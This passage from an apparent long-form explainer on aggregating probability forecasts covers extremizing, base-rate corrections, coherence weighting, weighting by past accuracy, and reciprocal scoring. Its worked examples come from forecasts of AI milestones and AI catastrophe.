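Here $p$ is the pooled probability and $a$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula raises the odds to the power $a$, which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by $a$. If $a$ is 1, the probability stays the same. A larger $a$ moves it towards 0 or 1, and an $a$ below 1 moves it towards 50%. For example, a pooled probability of 80% has odds of 4, so with $a = 2$ the odds become 16 and the probability becomes about 94%.

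| Pooled probability | $a = 1.5$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.28% | 0.015% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

With $a = 2$, a forecast of 60% rises by only nine percentage points, while a forecast of 5% becomes 18 times smaller. The choice of $a$ therefore matters most for forecasts of AI catastrophe, many of which are 5% or less.

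### Why an average can be too timid

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates the problem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two in three. If both see heads, their average is also two in three, but someone who had seen both flips would say three in four. The odds should rise from 2 to 3, which takes an $a$ of $\ln 3 / \ln 2 \approx 1.58$.

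Both experts are perfectly calibrated, because whenever one says two in three, the next flip lands heads two times in three. But when their average is two in three, the next flip lands heads three times in four, so the average is not calibrated. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that arithmetic averages of forecasts tend to be underconfident in this way.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the average is too close to 50% because of double counting. Each expert combines her own evidence with a shared starting point, here 50%. The average gives that starting point as much weight as a single expert does, but someone with all the evidence would give it less.

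The strongest case for extremizing is a group whose members have entirely separate evidence. Suppose $n$ forecasters start from the same log-odds $\ell_0$, and each then sees evidence that is independent of the others' once we know whether the event happens. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence adds to the log-odds, so someone who had seen everything would reach

$$\ell_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \ell_0) = \ell_0 + n\,(\bar\ell - \ell_0)$$

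where $\ell_i$ is forecaster $i$'s log-odds and $\bar\ell$ is their average. If the starting point is 50%, $\ell_0$ is zero and the right value of $a$ is $n$. The three forecasters who each said 80% should then reach odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, or 98.5%. If all three had instead read the same report and nothing else, the right value of $a$ would be 1 and the answer would stay at 80%. The best $a$ therefore depends on how much evidence a particular group shares.

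Random error can also leave averages too close to 50%. Someone who believes an event is 98% likely can overstate it by at most two points but can understate it by much more, so errors pull the average towards the middle. Jonathan Baron and his co-authors gave this reason for extremizing in 2014, alongside the argument about separate evidence. In Costello and Watts's model, an error rate of 10% requires an $a$ of 1.9 if the true probability is 2%, but only 1.3 if it is 80%. No single value of $a$ corrects both, so the formula is only an approximation even when random error is the only problem.

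In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested how different methods improve forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. They found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and use more of the forecasters' combined information. This supports the idea that averages leave evidence unused, but it does not show how much to extremize.

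### Away from 50%, or away from the base rate

The standard formula assumes that forecasters start from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), by Ville Satopää and Lyle Ungar, shows that the formula can move the average in the wrong direction when they start elsewhere. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that makes rain more likely than usual, so correcting for their separate evidence should raise the forecast. The standard formula lowers it because 30% is below 50%.

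The remedy is to measure the distance from the base rate. With $\ell_0$ as the log-odds of the base rate, the corrected log-odds are

$$\ell^* = \ell_0 + a\,(\bar\ell - \ell_0)$$

With $a = 1.5$, this raises the rain forecast from 30% to 36%, while the standard formula lowers it to 22%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016), which proposes another variant of extremizing, also describes moving the forecast away from a prior probability as the more precise version of the method.

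Few AI milestones have a base rate. If the pooled forecast for a milestone by 2035 is 30%, the standard formula with $a = 1.5$ moves it away from 50%, to 22%. If the forecasters started from 10%, moving the forecast away from 10% with the same $a$ gives 46%. Someone who extremizes an AI forecast without knowing the starting point may therefore move it in the wrong direction.

### A guarantee, and its limits

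Neyman and Roughgarden worked out how much to extremize when the analyst knows the starting point but not how the experts' evidence overlaps. In their setting, each expert sees a private signal and forecasts a quantity such as next year's economic growth. The analyst sees the forecasts but not the signals. Her result is how much she reduces the squared error from the starting point, as a share of the reduction achieved by an ideal forecaster who has seen every signal and knows how the signals relate to the quantity.

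No method can guarantee anything without an assumption about the signals. Suppose two experts each see a random 0 or 1, and the quantity is 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they match. Each expert can only say 0.5, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming "projective substitutes". Roughly, this means that signals have diminishing returns, so that an extra signal narrows the gap between what different groups of experts know. Their rule is then

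$$X = \mu + d\,(\bar y - \mu), \qquad d = \frac{k\left(\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}-2\right)}{k^2-k-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the starting point, $\bar y$ is the average forecast and $k$ is the number of experts. The factor $d$ grows with the number of experts but never exceeds $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$.

| Experts | Factor $d$ | Share guaranteed by averaging | Share guaranteed by extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 71% | 76% |
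| 3 | 1.42 | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 25% | 31% |

In one of their examples, economic growth has averaged 3% in the past, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.33%. With $d = 1.42$, the rule moves the average further from 3%, to 0.64%.

The limit of 1.73 is a compromise between two extremes. The ideal factor is $k$ if the quantity is the sum of the experts' independent signals, and 1 if all the experts see the same signal. The analyst cannot tell which situation she is in, so the rule protects her against the worst case. An analyst who has resolved questions from the same forecasters can do better by fitting the factor to those questions.

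The result does not carry over directly to the formula for probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden's setting excludes methods for extremizing probabilities. An analyst can treat a probability as a forecast of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, but the rule can then give impossible answers. If the base rate is 20% and a large panel averages 80%, the rule gives 20% + 1.73 × 60% = 124%. Capping this at 100% preserves the guarantee for squared error, but a 100% forecast receives an infinite log penalty if the event does not happen. Applying the factor to log-odds avoids impossible answers but loses the guarantee, which the theorem gives only for the linear rule and squared error.

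### Geopolitical tournaments and Metaculus

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts in an IARPA-funded tournament. In their model, each expert's log-odds are the true log-odds divided by $a$, plus random error. Multiplying the average log-odds by $a$ corrects the experts' shared tendency to give probabilities too close to 0.5. This method beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

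Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, reports that the best values of $a$ in that study lay between 1.16 and 3.92. With values in this range, a pooled 80% could become anything from 83% to 99.6%, and a pooled 5% anything from 3.2% to 0.001%. The tournament is good evidence that extremizing helped, but it gives little guidance on how far to push a small probability. Sevilla also warns that Satopää and colleagues found the best value in hindsight, which risks overfitting to one set of questions. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) objects to the general approach of averaging with a model that misdescribes how people forecast and then correcting the result with an ad hoc adjustment.

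The scoring system can also make extremizing look better than it is. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. The platform averages the Brier score over the time the question is open. If the event happens, the question closes early and a forecast of $x$ scores $(1-x)^2$. If it does not, the forecaster switches to 0% for the second half and her average is $x^2/2$. The expected score is

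$$0.6\,(1-x)^2 + 0.4 \cdot \frac{x^2}{2}$$

which is lowest at $x = 75\%$. Someone who exaggerates 60% to 75% expects a score of 0.150, while an honest forecaster expects 0.168. Under an ordinary Brier score the honest forecaster would do better, with 0.240 against 0.263. Questions about whether an AI milestone will arrive before a deadline can close early in the same way, so any test of extremizing on them should use a score without this flaw.

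Sevilla tested several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. He applied Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to log-odds, which he acknowledges goes beyond what they proved. The table gives each method's average penalty, where lower is better.

| Method | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 36%, the share of questions that resolved "yes" | 0.230 | 0.652 |
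| Arithmetic average | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log-odds average | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic average, extremized with $a = 1.60$ | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log-odds average, extremized with $a = 1.55$ | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds average, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds average, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

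Sevilla chose the values 1.55 and 1.60 because they did best on these same questions. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor came from theory and did almost as well, which is stronger evidence because the factor wasn't fitted to these questions. Using the base rate of 36% improved the scores further, but the analyst would have had to know that rate before the questions resolved.

The table also shows that switching from the arithmetic to the log-odds average improves the log penalty about as much as extremizing the log-odds average does. The log-odds average is often further from 50% than the arithmetic average, so switching to it already has some of the effect of extremizing. A value of $a$ fitted to one kind of average will therefore correct too much or too little when applied to another.

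A value fitted to old questions can also go out of date. By Metaculus' own measure, its users were 22% underconfident before 2020, but only about 4% underconfident in the period that followed. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, so a value of $a$ fitted to the early questions would have made the later forecasts too extreme. Neyman told Sevilla that analysts should ultimately derive the factor from data.

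### Crowds that need the opposite correction

Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared evidence can make the average too extreme. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown chance of heads, suppose each of two experts now sees two flips. If they see different flips and all four land heads, each expert says 75% and the right combined answer is 83%. If they have one flip in common and all three flips land heads, each expert still says 75%, but the right combined answer is 80%.

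If the shared flip and the first expert's private flip land heads, and the second expert's private flip lands tails, the experts say 75% and 50%, which average to 62.5%. Someone who saw all three flips, two heads and one tail, would say 60%. The average counts the shared head twice, so the correct adjustment moves it towards the starting point of 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing. In general, the more evidence experts share, the less the analyst should extremize.

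They tested their methods on more than a million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. Three machine-learning models produced the probabilities. The best combination was more extreme than the plain average, meaning further from the base rate, in 79.6% of the loan forecasts and 81.3% of the car forecasts, and less extreme in the rest. It reduced the log penalty only slightly, from 0.2347 to 0.2327 for the loans and from 0.2966 to 0.2925 for the cars. A beta transformation, an established method of extremizing, did worse than the plain average on the loans, with a penalty of 0.2359.

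This evidence comes from algorithms trained on the same data, so it may not apply to people. But Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a similar finding by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who reported in 2015 that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters. Members of these teams share what they know, so each person's forecast already reflects most of the team's evidence.

### Scenarios that no longer add up

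Extremizing each scenario separately breaks additivity. Suppose a panel's pooled probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are 50%, 30% and 20%. With $a = 2$, the formula leaves 50% alone and reduces the others to 15.5% and 5.9%, for a total of 71.4%. An analyst can repair the result with any of the methods for incoherent forecasts, or avoid the problem by raising every probability to the power $a$ and dividing by the total:

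$$p_j^* = \frac{p_j^a}{\sum_i p_i^a}$$

For these scenarios, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. With two outcomes, this formula is the same as the standard one.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Each scenario extremized | 50% | 15.5% | 5.9% | 71.4% |
| Then repaired by squared distance | 59.5% | 25.1% | 15.4% | 100% |
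| Then repaired by log-odds shift | 64.6% | 25.1% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Then repaired by rescaling | 70.0% | 21.7% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Powers divided by their total | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 100% |

The probability of rapid progress ends up between 8.2% and 15.4%, depending on a choice that has nothing to do with AI. As with geometric pooling, the result also depends on how the question divides the future into scenarios. If the analyst first merges moderate and rapid progress into "not slow", both outcomes have a probability of 50%, and extremizing changes neither. If she keeps all three scenarios, extremizing raises slow progress from 50% to 65.8%.

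The problem is worse for chains of conditions. Carlsmith's own probabilities for his six premises multiply to 5.1%. If a panel's pooled forecasts were the same, extremizing each premise with $a = 2$ and then multiplying would give 5.3%, because the premises above 50% rise while those below it fall. Multiplying first and then extremizing would give 0.3%, which is 18 times lower.

Extremizing can also widen contradictions between questions. With $a = 2$, the AI Impacts survey's 50% probability of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years does not change, while its 10% probability of full automation of labor within 50 years falls to 1.2%. If the gap comes from how the questions were worded, extremizing wrongly treats it as evidence.

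### A narrower arrival curve

Applying the standard formula to an arrival curve leaves the date with a 50% chance unchanged and moves the dates for other probabilities closer to it. In the Metaculus forecast for an AI settling a Millennium Prize Problem, setting $a$ to 2 lowers the chance before 2030 from 25% to 10%, leaves the chance by December 2035 at 50%, and raises the chance before August 2045 from 75% to 90%. The probability that it happens between 2030 and August 2045 therefore rises from 50% to 80%.

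The new curve is still coherent, because the formula never gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one. This holds only if the analyst extremizes the probabilities for the deadlines. Extremizing the probabilities for the periods between them separately would break additivity, as it does for scenarios.

Extremizing also shrinks the chance that a milestone comes very late or never. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. With $a = 2$, this becomes 94%, so the chance of no agreement by then falls from 20% to 6%. Someone planning for stalled AI progress would give it less than a third of its original weight, although nobody on the panel had learned anything new.

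Extremizing leaves the 50% year unchanged only if it pushes probabilities away from 50%. Alex Mennen, in a comment on Sevilla's post, suggested pushing away from earlier forecasts of the same question instead. The 2022 AI Impacts survey put the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence at 2060, and the next survey put it at 2047, so extremizing away from the 2022 forecast would move the date even earlier than 2047. That would make sense if each researcher had reacted to different news, but if they had all reacted to the same news, such as the release of a few well-known language models, their average would already reflect it.

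### Do the conditions hold for AI milestones?

Extremizing helps when forecasters have separate evidence, the analyst has a good estimate of $a$, and the forecasters do not share a bias. AI forecasters probably have some separate evidence. A robotics researcher and a language-model researcher know different things about how hard it will be to automate work, and the AI Impacts survey reached thousands of specialists. But most of them see the same benchmark results and product releases. Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same report, and users of public forecasting platforms can often see one another's forecasts.

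Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses a medical example to show the danger of mistaking shared evidence for separate evidence. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Two independent positive results would raise it to about 9%, but if the second test tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, the right figure is lower. Similarly, when two AI forecasters cite the same benchmark, their agreement should move the probability less than if they had separate evidence.

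A co-author of *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* suggested under Sevilla's post that analysts should extremize less when forecasts are close together, because experts who agree probably know the same things. This is a useful warning for panels that agree, but disagreement is weaker evidence of separate knowledge in AI than in other fields. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely even though they were all reviewing the same argument, so much of their disagreement was about how to interpret it.

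Estimating $a$ well requires many resolved questions. Suppose a panel's pooled forecast was 80% on each of 20 questions. If 16 of the events happened, the panel was calibrated and the best $a$ is 1. If 18 happened, the best $a$ is 1.6, and if 19 happened, it is 2.1. But 18 events would often happen by luck even if the panel was calibrated, because the standard deviation of the count is about 1.8. Luck has a larger effect when the AI questions are related, since one surprising model release can settle several of them at once. A value fitted to questions about the next year also may not suit questions about 2050, because forecasters are uncertain about different things over that period.

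A shared bias is the most serious problem, because extremizing helps only if the average is on the right side of the starting point. Todd's evidence that most AI forecasters underestimated progress suggests that it was often on the wrong side. Extremizing with $a = 1.5$ would have changed the 5% forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 to 1.2%, lowering its log score from −3.00 to −4.43.

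For catastrophes, extremizing also makes the choice of average matter more. With $a = 1.73$, the arithmetic average of Carlsmith's ten reviewers falls from 12.4% to 3.3%, the median from 2.75% to 0.2%, and the log-odds average from 1.5% to 0.07%. The ratio of the highest figure to the lowest rises from about 8 to about 46. Moving from 1.5% to 0.07% improves the log score by only 0.014 if no catastrophe happens, but worsens it by 3.05 if one does. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the true probability is below about 0.5%, and the reviewers disagree about whether it is.

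## Giving some forecasters more weight

Averaging and extremizing treat every forecaster alike, although some of them probably know more than others. A weighted average lets an analyst act on that:

$$\bar p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is forecaster $i$'s weight. Weights can matter as much as the choice of averaging rule. Giving the most worried of Carlsmith's ten reviewers, at 65%, as much weight as the other nine combined raises the group's arithmetic average from 12.4% to 35.8%.

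Giving some forecasters more weight requires evidence about who is better. This evidence can come from how well a forecaster's answers fit together, how accurate their earlier forecasts were, or how their answers compare with those of other forecasters.

### Weights from a forecaster's own answers

Coherence weighting gives less weight to people who contradict themselves. The analyst repairs each person's answers by squared distance, measures how far they moved, and turns that distance into a weight:

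$$\iota = \sqrt{\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2}, \qquad w = e^{-\beta\,\iota}$$

The $p_j$ are the forecaster's original answers and the $q_j$ are the repaired ones. A coherent forecaster has $\iota = 0$ and a weight of 1. The tuning parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty for incoherence. If $\beta$ is 0, all forecasters have the same weight, and if it is very large, only the most coherent ones have much influence.

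Suppose three people forecast slow, moderate and rapid AI progress:

| | Original answers | Repaired answers | $\iota$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 50%, 40%, 25% | 45%, 35%, 20% | 0.087 |
| Forecaster C | 50%, 50%, 50% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.289 |

The combined probability of rapid progress then depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Rapid progress |
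|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 13.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0002 | almost 0 | 10.0% |

*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) compares this exponential formula with two others in which a person's weight depends on the rest of the panel. The first gives each person a weight of $\left((\iota_{\max} - \iota)/\iota_{\max}\right)^\beta$, where $\iota_{\max}$ is the least coherent member's $\iota$. The second ranks people from most to least coherent and uses $(1/\text{rank})^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the two formulas give rapid progress a probability of 14.1% and 17.0%, respectively. The first formula always gives the least coherent person a weight of zero, so in a panel of two it uses only one forecast. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula because its results are easier to predict and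 it allows a mild penalty.

### How much of the gain comes from weighting

Coherence weighting usually comes after repair, which improves accuracy by itself. A comparison with the plain average of the original answers therefore measures the combined gain from both steps. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports that this combined gain was up to 30% in two studies.

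Some of the data came from 58 psychology students, who judged four statements on each of 60 topics. On the first moon landing, for example, they gave probabilities that the first man to walk on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was either of them.

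Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers after repairing everyone's, so that any further gain came from the weights alone. They simulated panels of up to 100 people by drawing repeatedly from the students. Weighting cut the average absolute error by at most 21.4%, using the rank formula with $\beta = 100$ and a panel of 100. Milder weights gained less. Every statement was either true or false, so plain averaging could not reduce this measure of error.

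They also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island. Participants received some of the probabilities, such as how common each species was and how often it carried a certain gene, and had to work out the rest. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0% compared with equal weights, again after repair.

The largest test used the half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* compares weighted repair with the same kind of repair using equal weights. The weighted version was significantly more accurate and took about as long to compute. The paper tests two measures of a person's credibility, one based on her incoherence and one on her distance from the consensus.

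Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, used both forecasts and events with known probabilities. They asked for some probabilities directly and derived others from judgments of how much more likely one event was than another. Repair improved accuracy in every case. The gain from weighting depended on which of these methods they used and on the weighting formula, and it was larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

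Weighting did not help at all in one experiment with intelligence analysts. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British analysts a description of a detained man and asked for the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of twelve characteristics. From this information, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

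The analysts' four probabilities added up to an average of 154% in one group and 177% in the other. Repairing them reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and then averaging all 50 people with equal weights reduced it to 0.09. Coherence weights with $\beta = 5$ did slightly worse than equal weights. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been perfectly coherent and received full weight, with an error of about 0.14, slightly smaller than the average analyst's after repair. Coherence on this task was therefore poor evidence that someone had understood the clues.

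### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

Collins and colleagues give two explanations for the gains from weighting. In the turtle task, the rules of probability lead to the correct answer, so people who apply them are both coherent and accurate. In the moon question, coherence is only a sign that someone may know the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first gives 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "one of the two", and these answers are coherent even if she has never heard of additivity.

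Coherence is a better sign of knowledge when it is hard to achieve by other means. Half of the students saw the related statements one after another, and the other half saw all 60 topics before returning to any of them. Weighting by coherence improved the second group's forecasts more. A student who didn't know the answer could still make her numbers add up when the related questions were together, but when they were far apart, she had probably forgotten her earlier answers. An analyst who wants to find knowledgeable people should therefore make consistency harder, even though this makes the original answers worse.

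Steep weights are risky because some people are coherent for the wrong reasons. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but gave them an error of about 0.25. With $\beta = 100$, some simulated panels became slightly less accurate as they grew from 25 people to 100, since a larger panel was more likely to include one of these four. In the general-knowledge task, steeper weights reduced the average error but beat equal weights in fewer of the simulated panels. The steeper weights often selected people who were both coherent and certain, sometimes of the wrong answer.

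Removing a rule from the measure can reduce the problem. Giving 50% to a statement and 50% to its opposite satisfies the rule that the two must add up to 100%, so Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored that rule and checked only whether the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin added up to the probability for "one of the two". Someone who answers 50% to all three fails this check, and with $\beta = 10$ her weight falls to 0.06.

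Neither explanation fits AI forecasts well. The rules of probability can't be used to work out the year in which machines will do every job, and nobody knows that year the way people know who first walked on the moon. Certainty about a distant milestone is more often a sign of overconfidence than of knowledge. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 is coherent, so with steep weights she might count for more than someone who thought carefully and gave 3%, 8% and 7%.

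Simple checks may also not separate good forecasters from average ones. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, found that such checks catch only very bad forecasters and that the best AI agents rarely fail them. If everyone passes, every $\iota$ is zero and the weighted average equals the plain average.

Another possibility is to measure coherence on separate questions. In the general-knowledge task, weights based on a person's other answers helped only a little, and only when the related statements were far apart. These weights worked better in the turtle task, probably because it required the same skill throughout. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. People with higher scores were more accurate in three forecasting tournaments,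 and the score predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait or demographic measure in the study.

Such a questionnaire would let an analyst weight AI forecasters who never answered linked AI questions. It is less clear how much this would improve the combined forecast. Even the trait that best predicts individual accuracy may predict it only weakly, and averaging already removes much of the extra error that careless forecasters make.

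### Weights from past accuracy

The decision analyst Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Besides the questions of interest, the analyst asks about quantities in the same field whose true values she knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and the truth should fall below them 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The three values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

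If $r_k$ are these expected shares and $s_k$ are the actual shares over $N$ questions, the calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \;\ge\; 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{r_k}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that luck alone would make a calibrated expert's results look at least this far off. Her weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, and experts below a cutoff get no weight. With ten questions, the scores could look like this:

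| True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The last expert gets almost no weight because her ranges were much too narrow, with six of the ten true values falling outside them. However, the first two rows differ by a single outcome, and that one outcome cuts the expert's score by more than half. Ten questions is not an unusually small number, since a collection of 49 such studies contains 580 questions with known answers, about 12 per study.

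Forecasting tournaments provide longer records. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and described growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. If accuracy did not persist, weights based on past accuracy would reflect luck.

An accurate forecaster may add little if she repeats what everyone else says. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2015) therefore measures each person's contribution by comparing the group's score with and without her. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 10% to an event that happens. Their average is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Without the third person, the average would have been 70% and the score 0.09, so she worsened the group's score by 0.16. Without the first, the score would have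 been 0.42, so he improved it by 0.17.

Budescu and Chen measure how much each person's forecasts improve or worsen the crowd's score, averaged over many questions. They drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest by their contributions. In a test with 1,233 people and almost 200 current events, this beat models with equal weights. Few AI question sets have close to 200 resolved questions that the same people answered.

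### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, a plain average often does as well as a weighted one or better, even though unequal weights should help if some forecasters are better than others. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises largely because the weights have to be estimated, which adds error.

Suppose two people forecast scores on AI benchmarks. Their errors are independent and average out to zero. The first person's average squared error is 100 (a typical error of 10 points) and the second person's is 150 (about 12 points). If the first person's weight is $w$ and the second's is $1 - w$, the combined forecast has an average squared error of

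$$100\,w^2 + 150\,(1-w)^2 = 60 + 250\,(w - 0.6)^2$$

The ideal weight for the first forecaster is therefore 60%, which gives an error of 60, compared with 62.5 for equal weights. Although one forecaster is clearly better than the other, using the ideal weights instead of equal ones would reduce the error by only 4%.

The analyst has to estimate the ideal weights from how the two people did on earlier questions. If she has ten resolved questions and the errors follow a bell curve, her estimate of $w$ will typically be off by about 0.15, and the combined forecast will have an average squared error of about 65, which is worse than with equal weights. She needs about 23 resolved questions before her estimated weights do better on average than equal ones. If the second person's squared error is 120 instead of 150, she needs about 120 questions.

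Weights are harder to estimate for larger panels, because the analyst must estimate more of them from the same outcomes. No set of weights can remove an error that all the forecasters share.

A compromise is to move the estimated weights partway back to equality. With ten questions, going halfway gives an average squared error of about 62.1. This is too small an improvement over equal weights to matter much, but the compromise protects the analyst from the worst results of relying on a short record.

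The tournament on long-term risks that began in 2022 had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025. In the example, that many questions would be enough to detect a forecaster whose squared error is 50% larger, but not one whose squared error is 20% larger.

### Weights from other forecasters' judgments

An analyst cannot wait for outcomes on a question about 2100, but she can compare the forecasters with one another now. The simplest method gives less weight to people far from the consensus. If she applies the exponential formula with $\beta = 10$ to each of Carlsmith's reviewers, using the distance from their median of 2.75% in place of $\iota$, the average falls from 12.4% to 3.2%. The reviewer who said 65% gets almost no weight. The result is close to the median, which a planner could have used directly without suggesting that anyone had measured the reviewers' skill.

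Researchers can also score forecasters on metapredictions, which are predictions of other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and his co-authors proposed in 2021, forecasters work in two separate groups, and each person's score depends on how closely she predicts the other group's median without seeing its answers. If she thinks that group is competent and has similar evidence, her best guess at its median is her own honest estimate. Researchers can score her as soon as both groups have answered.

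*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article about identifying good forecasters, says that scoring people on their predictions of the crowd's forecast is almost as effective as scoring them against real outcomes, though it usually requires a large sample of forecasts. Someone who can predict a fairly accurate crowd's forecast can produce a fairly accurate forecast herself.

But if the crowd is wrong, these methods favor people who share or anticipate its mistake. Suppose one forecaster had given AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, when top forecasters gave it 5%. Reciprocal scoring against a group with a median of 5% would have given her less weight, because her 60% would have had a squared error of 0.30 and an answer of 5% would have had an error of zero. After the Riemann proof, though, her forecast would have had the better Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.90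 for the 5% forecast.

She could also have noticed that the others didn't have her evidence and answered 5% to earn a good score. Her metaprediction would then have been honest, but it would have hidden what she believed. According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated AI progress, so reciprocal scoring over the past few years might have given the most weight to the people who were best at predicting that underestimate.

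An analyst can keep dissent visible by asking each person for her own forecast and her guess at the average of the others' forecasts. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* uses these guesses to set weights within a single question, to correct for shared information and give private information more influence. The method combines point estimates, such as the year in which a milestone will arrive, rather than probabilities. A person who says 2030 and correctly expects the others to say 2045 has shown that she understands the common view, but she may still be wrong to disagree with it.

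LEAP's scenario questions also ask for metapredictions, but the panel will vote at the end of 2030, after seeing what happened. A shared mistake in today's forecasts can therefore still lower the forecasters' scores. Panels in the next few decades won't have seen the outcome when they judge forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100.

### What an AI survey would have to ask

| Source of weights | What each person must answer | AI questions that provide it |
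|---|---|---|
| Own coherence | At least two logically linked questions, preferably far apart | Overall forecasts alongside forecasts for each scenario or premise |
| Past accuracy | Dozens of questions that resolve soon | The 2022 tournament, and some questions on LEAP and Metaculus |
| Other forecasters | The question itself and a guess at the others' answers | LEAP's scenario questions ask only for the guess |

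The best-known contradictions in AI forecasts can't be used to weight forecasters by coherence. In the AI Impacts survey, they appear only between groups of respondents, so $\iota$ can't be calculated for any individual. The FAOL group did answer linked questions about single occupations, but just before the question about all occupations, which made it easy to be consistent without knowing much.

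Linked answers test coherence only if the link between them is exact. The Carlsmith reviewer may have been coherent when he gave 65% overall, although his premises multiplied to 44%. If an analyst treats the two figures as forecasts of one event anyway, $\iota$ is 0.148, and with $\beta = 10$ the reviewer's weight falls to 0.23. If the other nine reviewers keep full weight, the average for all ten then falls from 12.4% to 8.0%.

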